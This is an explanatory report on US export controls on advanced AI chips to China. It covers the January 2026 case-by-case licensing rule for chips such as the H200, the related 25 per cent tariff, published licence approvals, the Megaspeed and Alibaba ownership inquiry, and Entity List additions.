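Suppose a server maker made the sale in case B in September 2025 without a licence.

| Reading | Sale in September 2025 | Same sale in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS suspended only the new obligations | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial; the seller broke the rules | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The licence requirement was not in effect | Lawful without a licence | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
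| The requirement stayed in law, but BIS had promised not to enforce it | Unlawful on paper; the seller could argue that it relied on the announcement | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The third reading fits the documents best. The requirement was in the regulations throughout, and the press release contained no exception for Chinese-owned buyers. If Nvidia had sold the servers directly to the subsidiary, it would have needed a licence anyway, because a letter it had received from the Commerce Department required one.

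## The January 2026 change to the presumption of denial

While the status of Chinese subsidiaries abroad was in doubt, BIS made it easier to sell some of the same chips to China itself. On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips in China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a client alert on JD Supra. BIS wrote the policy into the EAR on 15 January 2026. A seller still needs a licence to send an H200 to Beijing, but BIS now reviews the application case by case if the chip is below two performance ceilings, the seller exports it from the United States and the end user is in China or Macau. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply if they don't expect a refusal.

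### The two ceilings

The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips, and it often limits how fast a large AI model can run. BIS counts memory both inside and beside the processor's package, so a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by moving some of the memory outside the package.

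| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s | No |

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide for data-centre customers, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, based on a rounded speed of 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. AMD's figure of about 1,307 trillion gives the slightly higher TPP in the table. Both values are less than 1 per cent below the ceiling. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second, and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 36,000.

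A smaller Blackwell chip could meet the rule's performance thresholds. The B200 joins two processor dies, and a product with one die and half the memory would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s. In its summary of the rule, BIS limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, which would exclude a new product designed to meet the thresholds, but the regulation itself does not contain that limit.

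### What a seller has to show

An application gets case-by-case review only if the seller provides all of the following, or commits to submit the certification before export:

- The number of units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, and the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other devices, built-in memory and peak power consumption. It must explain any change in the specifications since launch.
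- Evidence that the exports will not delay orders from US customers for any of its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users.
- Evidence that the computing power it exports to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of what it has shipped for use in the United States, counting the same product since its launch.
- Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no company on the Entity List or other barred party will take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
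- A description of how the buyer checks its customers' identities to keep barred parties out.
- A list of intended remote users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, assurance that barred parties will not get access to the chips or to models trained on them. The buyer and its customers must also not pass on the weights of such models to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
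- A description of the buyer's physical security.
- Confirmation that an independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States, with the laboratory's name and address.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers since the chip's launch, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The limit rises with each US sale, so it favours established products. A chip made only for the Chinese market could not qualify because it would have no US sales. The rule has no separate limit on new products, but this cap may have much of the same effect.

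The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial interest in the sale, and not be controlled by a company based in Macau or a D:5 country. It can test a sample that it picks from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

Testing before export can establish how powerful a chip is, but compliance with the conditions on users depends on what happens afterwards. BIS plans to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely, though it has few ways to find out who is renting a server in Beijing. The seller has to certify facts it learns mostly from its Chinese customer. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns exporters of this "certification risk".

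### How the United States collects its 25 per cent

Trump imposed the payment as an import tariff rather than through the BIS rule. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation he signed the day before the rule took effect, sets a 25 per cent duty. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups and several other domestic uses, but not chips that enter the country only to continue to China. It also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim on duty paid for goods they re-export.

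The new policy of case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries, and transfers within China, still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) confirms. Nvidia would pay no US tariff if it shipped H200s straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, but its license application would face that presumption. A seller that wants case-by-case review therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff, have them tested and export them again. If 1,000 H200s are worth $30 million on import, the tariff is $7.5 million.

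BIS presents the testing as a security measure, and it does guard against manufacturers understating a chip's performance. But a laboratory in Taiwan could run the same tests, so the administration probably routes the chips through the US in large part to raise revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the administration chose an import duty. The tests must take place in US "customs territory". Foreign-trade zones, where companies can hold goods without paying duty, generally count as outside that territory, so a seller apparently cannot avoid the tariff by testing its chips in one.

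The tariff covers a narrower range of chips than the review policy. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists two ranges. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which includes the H200. The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, which includes the MI325X. Nvidia's H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but a bandwidth of only about 3,350 GB/s. It qualifies for case-by-case review but is not subject to the tariff.

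### Easier in Beijing than in Malaysia

A Chinese company that wants to install H200s in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, although it could get case-by-case review if it installed them in Beijing. BIS kept the presumption for every buyer outside China and Macau that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Routing the chips through the United States, testing them and paying the duty would not remove the presumption.

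BIS also resolved the overlap between the 2025 presumptions of denial and approval. If an application falls under more than one policy, the policy for Macau and D:5 now prevails, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Frankfurt faces a presumption of denial. A German company's office in Shanghai benefits from the change because case-by-case review depends on where the end user is, not who owns it.

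The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for treating Chinese companies more strictly abroad than at home. Its press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), does not mention the difference.

One possible reason is that ownership is harder to trace abroad, whereas the chips' destination is at least disclosed when a sale names a large Beijing company as the user. The restriction may also protect American cloud companies, since a Chinese competitor with H200s in Malaysia could win customers across South-East Asia. And it limits the total number of chips that Chinese companies can get, because China's government can restrict imports into China more easily than purchases for a data centre in Malaysia.

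Malaysia looks like the safer place, though, because the Chinese military could commandeer servers in Beijing much more easily than servers in Malaysia, and US officials have a better chance of inspecting a Malaysian site. The headquarters test also serves less purpose for a chip that Chinese companies may now be able to import. None of the possible reasons explains why BIS could not offer the Malaysian site the same review on the same conditions. A seller could volunteer the same evidence to rebut the presumption of denial, but BIS has not indicated that this would be enough.

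### The argument over selling to China at all

Under Secretary Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will keep depending on them, and that the revenue will go to American companies instead of Huawei. The supply conditions are meant to ensure that these sales do not leave American customers with fewer chips.

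Opponents focus on how China would use the computing power. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that witnesses at the same January hearing also expected more access to American chips to help China's military. Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren also raised the military uses and demanded the licensing records, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. A week after the rule took effect, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

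The rule is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier finding that even small quantities of advanced chips could help foreign militaries. BIS did not withdraw that finding or explain why it no longer warranted a presumption of denial. The ban on military users partly addresses this risk, but it depends on the certifications that BIS will find hardest to check. The argument that exports will make China dependent on US chips is also uncertain, because China's government has been trying to prevent that dependence.

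### Licences for 879,868 chips

Licensing records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export control statute to publish the records for Nvidia and AMD sales to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports applications for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Press reports of the records give the exact number approved as 879,868, from December 2025 to May 2026. Applications for some of the other 2.5 million or so chips may still have been pending rather than refused.

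EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

If Tencent's chips are H200s and MI325Xs, they total about 2.7 billion TPP, more than three times the three-year quota that the diffusion rule would have given a country such as Switzerland.

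Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Being on the list does not in itself violate the rule's condition on military users, which relies on separate definitions in the EAR. The House committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible "chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales, but this is not a BIS finding.

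Case-by-case review is supposed to leave the outcome open. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. If so, the individual reviews may have been less thorough than the list of conditions suggests.

### Few deliveries, and Beijing's own limits

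The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China's government had become the main obstacle, because it wanted companies to rely less on American technology and to use Chinese processors where they could.

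By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s under import permits that Beijing was granting case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that this meant keeping the chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

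In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The story, which AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also cites an earlier report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training models. There was still demand for the chips. An unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules.

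The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips. Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before mid-July unlikely. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, some may have arrived by other routes, or the estimate may be too high.

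On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Russia, Iran and the other embargoed countries

Among D:5 countries, only China gained case-by-case review. A seller seeking to send an H200 to Russia, Iran or Zimbabwe still faces a presumption of denial, on top of any other sanctions.

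The wording leaves two small openings. Because the policy depends on the end user's location, a Russian company's office in Shanghai appears to qualify for case-by-case review, though BIS would have good reason to refuse. A Russian or Iranian company might also rent H200s in China, if the application lists it as a remote user, BIS approves and no other restriction applies. The duty to list remote users covers Macau and only seven of the 22 D:5 countries, so applicants need not list a user from Burma or Sudan.

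### The Beijing company and its Singapore subsidiary

In case A, the seller can now get case-by-case review for the 1,000 H200s if it brings them through the United States and meets the conditions. The order is much smaller than the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for Alibaba. The Beijing company also needs its own government's permission to import the chips, and since November the seller would have to find ones that Nvidia has already supplied.

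In case B, BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for the Singapore subsidiary's servers in Malaysia. The subsidiary might get the same computing power if its parent imported the chips to Beijing and the subsidiary used them over a network. The January rule does not forbid this, but the seller would have to name the subsidiary in its licence application if the subsidiary were going to rent the chips remotely.

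## Chinese companies' access to chips through firms abroad

A Chinese company can use American AI chips outside China without owning them or being named on the order. The headquarters test applied very differently to the various ways of doing this. The table follows BIS's view that the test never lapsed.

| How the Chinese company gets the computing power | Position under the headquarters test before 19 November 2026 |
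|---|---|
| Its foreign subsidiary buys the chips, as in case B | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| It buys through a company that conceals its Chinese parent | Licence needed, but someone has to find the parent first |
| It buys through a company that has restructured and no longer has a Chinese parent | No licence needed |
| It rents from an independent operator, as in case C | No licence needed |

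The worldwide paragraph that BIS relied on in its May 2026 guidance has no "knowledge" condition, so a sale to a subsidiary that conceals its parent could be unlawful even if the seller was deceived. In practice, though, nobody applies for a licence or brings a case until the parent is discovered.

The fullest public evidence on these routes comes from dealings between Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips.

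### Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore

Direct buying by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary is legally the simplest case, but there is little evidence of how often it happens. The size and outcome of the reported licence applications for Alibaba in Malaysia are unknown.

Alibaba also has a subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions. It dates from July 2023, and its registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases with its shopping business Lazada, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. If Apex had ordered H200s for Malaysia in its own name, the seller would have needed a licence, as in case B, because Alibaba is a Chinese company.

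Apex instead ordered computing capacity from Megaspeed, which ordered the hardware. If Megaspeed was an independent company, this was the arrangement in case C, and no licence was needed. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent or was buying the chips for Alibaba, the sellers needed licences.

### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games business. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces its record in Singapore, where it registered in September 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it took its present name, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is also the name of the Chinese businesswoman better known as Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November that year. In November a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner.

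The headquarters test took effect the same month. That is suggestive, but the reorganisation had begun seven months before BIS announced the test.

Megaspeed and its parent are both registered in Singapore, and a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, is the sole director of each. A seller who checked only the register would have found no Chinese headquarters, though further checks might have raised doubts. In November 2026 a reporter visited the address that Swiftdata had registered in April and found an interior design firm there. US agents who visited Megaspeed in June 2025 interviewed Alice Huang as its chief executive, according to the Department of Justice (2026), although she had stopped being a director 19 months earlier. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 but did not answer The Straits Times' questions about her role before then.

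None of this settles whether the headquarters test applied. If a Chinese company owns Swiftdata, directly or through other companies, Megaspeed has a restricted ultimate parent. If the people who run Swiftdata work in China, Swiftdata may count as "headquartered" there. But if an individual owns Swiftdata and its managers actually work in Singapore, the test probably does not apply, even if the owner is Chinese. US investigators have been looking into the ownership for more than a year, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and have not announced a conclusion.

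### What Megaspeed ordered

In December 2026 Reuters described 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, nominally worth $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not show what Megaspeed spent. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained any required export licences. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the main story and gives the total in Singapore dollars. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries.

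Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a server maker in California. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023.

| Equipment | Price | Chips, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 servers with H100s | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 1,088 servers with H100s | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 2,248 servers with H200s | $547 million | 18,000 |
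| 818 servers with H200s | About $199 million | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 systems (Blackwell) | $804 million | 17,900 |

The chip numbers are inferred from the prices. The H100 and H200 servers cost about $244,000 each, which fits the usual eight-chip design. The GB300 systems cost about $3.2 million each, which fits a full rack of 72 chips. On that basis, the five orders come to about 70,000 chips for $2.4 billion.

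Megaspeed also recorded an $897 million agreement with the Malaysian firm YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity over seven years, and a proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology for another 100 megawatts. Other entries in its records concern sites in Thailand and Indonesia.

The GB300 order dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The list could stop Nvidia from dealing with Megaspeed, but Speedmatrix was ordering from Aivres, and an Nvidia chip can pass through several companies before it reaches a data centre. If Aivres delivered the systems, the list was ineffective. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it. Aivres is in California, so a sale to it by Nvidia would not be an export. The first sale that needed a licence would be Aivres's own shipment abroad.

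### Alibaba as a customer

Apex appears repeatedly in the records as a buyer of computing services. Two entries from March 2025 concern refundable deposits, one of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and one of $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both amended an agreement that runs until March 2028. Another agreement, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules", and an Indonesian project covers 625 systems for about $340 million. A further supplement, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of capacity, with delivery due by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.)

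Some of these numbers match the hardware orders. The number of modules, 2,248, is also the number of H200 servers that Speedmatrix ordered for $547 million. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, so 249 racks would supply exactly 44,820 petaflops. This is probably not a coincidence, and Megaspeed seems to have ordered at least these two batches to meet Alibaba's requirements.

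The deposits also suggest that the customer is acting much like a buyer. They come to about $3.45 million per system, which is close to what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 rack. Cheong and Liang found that Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

Culper Research, an American firm that bets on falling share prices, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its allegation alone would be weak evidence. The contract records, which Reuters reviewed later, make the financing part of the allegation considerably more plausible.

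However, paying for a supplier's equipment does not make the customer the owner. Companies in many industries pay deposits so that a supplier can build what they have ordered, and lenders often take security over machines they will never operate. The 2023 test was about who received the chips. If Speedmatrix owned the servers, kept them in its own data centres and controlled who used them, then Speedmatrix received the chips and Apex received a service.

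The argument that Apex was the real recipient would depend on whether it could, for example, decide where the servers went, shut other customers out or take the machines at the end of the contract. If Apex ever enforced its security interest and took possession of the servers, that transfer to a Chinese-owned company would need a licence. The records do not show hardware reaching China, and they do not identify who used the computing power or show whether Chinese firms used it remotely.

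Alibaba apparently relied on other suppliers besides Megaspeed. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in South-East Asia. Payments to a supplier with no Chinese links would be a clearer example of case C than the dealings with Megaspeed.

### The investigation

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement it issued with the Department of Justice in November 2026. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The following month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an "end-use check", an inspection to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

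Press accounts of what followed differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its work after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes, in *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), attributes the pause to a request from prosecutors. Agencies often step back when prosecutors take over, so a pause need not indicate wrongdoing. The departments issued their joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, but it did not mention the lawyer.

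Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China. That would be a violation whoever owned the company, because sending such chips to China has required a licence since 2022. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips. Before November 2026, selling such access was generally lawful if Megaspeed had bought the chips lawfully.

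Neither the joint statement nor the later Entity List rule says that diversion took place. EconoTimes reported no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November, and Liang reported on 24 November that the American and Singaporean investigations were continuing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said on 12 November that it had hired a US law firm to inventory its processors and review its compliance. An inventory could show fairly directly whether processors were diverted, if outsiders can check it.

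### The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of spying for China. The reported relationship is relevant to the export controls because she had run one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region while he was pressing Washington to preserve access to the Chinese market. Reuters could not verify reports that she had helped arrange smuggling, or her alleged links to the Chinese government. China calls the accusations groundless.

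Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that members of both parties wanted tougher limits on China's access to chips, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days.

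Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back on 23 November, the day after Trump called for it. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, quotes Trump's claim that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence that Huang acted unlawfully. Trump also wrote that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls. His statement about Huang does not clear Megaspeed or settle whether Nvidia's sales staff asked enough about Megaspeed's ownership.

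### The Entity List additions of 23 November

Hours after the reinstatement, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists all seven from the official notice: Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). Sellers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary spare parts, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

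BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. BIS needs much less evidence to find such a risk than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and will contest the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). BIS did not list Alibaba itself in that notice.

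Chris McGuire, the former official who had thought Chinese companies were buying Blackwell chips at scale, doubted that the listing would stop AI chip sales at all. BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods, and nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips come from Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson replied that it was now unlawful to export advanced chips to Megaspeed even if a foreign factory had made them.

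BIS's argument is stronger for advanced chips. Since January 2025, § 734.9(h) has brought foreign-made 3A090 chips under the EAR regardless of destination, and the listing covers everything subject to the EAR. The footnote might still have mattered for weaker foreign-made chips and other equipment that § 734.9(h) does not cover.

The listing affects Apex's chip purchases less than it might seem, because the headquarters test already required a licence for any advanced chips that Apex bought itself, with the same presumption of denial. The listing extends the licence requirement to other goods and serves as a warning to suppliers and banks. It changes much more for Megaspeed, because the US government had never announced that Megaspeed was a restricted buyer.

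### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS listed the seven companies by name because a listing does not normally extend to a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS tried to change this with the Affiliates Rule. Under that rule, a company faces the same restrictions as a listed party if listed parties own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. BIS adds the holdings of different listed parties together, so two that own 25 per cent each meet the threshold.

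The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Shortly before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, without explaining why it chose two months. The rule will then come back into force unless BIS acts again. BIS says it will consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so the final version may differ.

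Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang. BIS put four Megaspeed subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. If all four are among the seven, and the group has not changed, the other three are unlisted. The Affiliates Rule would restrict those three automatically because Megaspeed owns them, but the rule is suspended. During the suspension, the Entity List covers a sale to one of them only if a listed company is also a party to the sale.

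The rule would not have helped BIS before 23 November, because nobody in Megaspeed's known chain of ownership was on the list. The rule also does not extend to a listed company's owners, so listing Apex does not restrict Alibaba or the other companies that Alibaba owns.

### One chain of ownership under both tests

Suppose a Beijing company on the Entity List owns half of a Singapore holding company, and a Singaporean investment fund owns the other half. The holding company owns all of a Malaysian firm, which orders 1,000 H200s.

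If the Affiliates Rule were in force, the seller would only need to calculate ownership shares. The listed company owns 50 per cent of the holding company and, through it, 50 per cent of the Malaysian firm, so both would be restricted.

The headquarters test gives no clear answer, because BIS has not explained whether one of two equal owners can be the "ultimate parent".

Changing the shareholdings changes which test is stricter. The table considers only these two tests and ignores the separate licence requirement for Malaysia.

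| Who owns the Singapore holding company | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing company not on the Entity List, 100% | Licence needed | No effect |
| Listed Beijing company, 60% | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Listed Beijing company, 50% | Unclear | Licence needed |
| Listed Beijing company, 49% | Unclear if it has control; otherwise no licence | Not covered, but a warning sign |
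| Two listed Chinese companies, 30% and 20% | Probably no licence | Licence needed |

The first row matters most for AI chips. A list can restrict only the companies on it and, under the Affiliates Rule, companies they own. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, while buyers' networks kept shifting to new intermediaries. The headquarters test needs no updating because it covers every subsidiary of a Chinese company, including those formed after BIS introduced the test.

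A threshold is easier for honest sellers to apply, but buyers can also avoid it more easily by staying under it. BIS could combine the two tests by restricting any company in which owners based in a D:5 country or Macau hold at least 50 per cent, as well as any company whose ultimate parent is based there. That would answer most of the questions about joint ventures without letting controlled subsidiaries escape the restrictions by selling a few shares.

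Neither test works well when ownership is concealed. Under both, a nominee who holds shares for someone else looks like an owner, and a false shareholder register hides the parent company and makes ownership calculations wrong. The ownership checks that BIS has expected since November 2026 are broader than either test, and a seller making them should at least ask why an unlisted firm with one director can order hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers.

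### Moving the head office to Singapore

A company can also change its legal position openly by moving its headquarters. Some Chinese-founded technology companies have moved theirs to Singapore, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". The company behind the AI agent Manus moved there from China in 2025. Companies have ordinary reasons to move, such as reaching foreign investors and customers, so a move is not evidence that a company wants to get around chip controls.

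A company that has really moved its management out of China and has no parent left there appears to pass the headquarters test. An Entity List restriction is more durable, because a listed company that moves its head office stays on the list until BIS removes it.

Megaspeed's Singapore company had existed since 2015, so it did not have to move its head office to look Singaporean. In 2023 its name, owner and business changed. A seller who compared the old and new records could have seen the connection with 7Road, but under the headquarters test a past Chinese connection is only a reason to ask who owns the company now.

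BIS could restrict companies based on where their founders come from or where most of their staff work. That would catch some companies that moved to evade the controls, but also many that had left China for good. It would also weaken companies' incentive to leave.

### How much computing power is involved

Estimates for the whole market rest on little evidence. An anonymous industry source told Reuters in May 2026 that Chinese companies had bought "hundreds of thousands" of chips abroad, but did not explain how they reached that figure. The figures for Megaspeed have a clearer basis, but they cover only one company and do not show how much of its capacity Chinese customers used.

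The five large orders in the records come to about 70,000 chips, assuming the servers are the standard designs. The H100s and H200s total about 825 million TPP. The GB300s add about 717 million at their 16-bit rating, and possibly more in another number format. The total, roughly 1.5 billion TPP, is nearly twice what the diffusion rule would have allowed a country such as Switzerland over three years. This total could be too high, because Reuters could not confirm delivery, or too low, because these are only some of the largest orders.

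Import values give a higher figure. Liang cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At the prices implied by the order records, about $31,000 per chip for the older servers and $45,000 for the GB300 systems, that would buy 100,000 to 150,000 chips. The true number would be lower if much of the money went on networking equipment.

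A third approach is to count what Alibaba's subsidiary ordered. If the 615 and 440 systems in the March 2025 entries are racks of 72 chips, Apex was seeking access to about 76,000 Blackwell chips, or about 44,000 if the 440 are part of the 615. The records do not rule out either reading.

These calculations overlap, so their results cannot be added together. Bloomberg described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. If it imported 100,000 to 150,000 chips in nearly three years, the anonymous source's estimate of "hundreds of thousands" is plausible as a total for all the chips that Chinese companies could use abroad, by any route. It is harder to believe as the number that their subsidiaries bought outright in about a year.

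Even the lower figures are large compared with China's licensed imports. Megaspeed's five orders total about as many chips as BIS approved Nvidia to sell to Alibaba in China, and few of the approved chips have reached the mainland.

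## The November 2026 rule on rented computing and the end of the diffusion rule

Until November 2026, a Beijing company could rent a cluster of H200s in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and get back a trained AI model, normally without anyone involved needing a licence. BIS had held for almost 18 years that renting out a computer is not exporting it. The November rule keeps that principle but requires a licence for the chips that make large rentals possible. It also repealed the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS promised to rescind it.

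### The older view of cloud computing

The EAR govern goods, software and technology. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The customer sends data and receives results, while the machine stays where it is.

BIS took a similar view of hosted software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Making a program available for download abroad was an export, but letting foreigners use it on an American server was not, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

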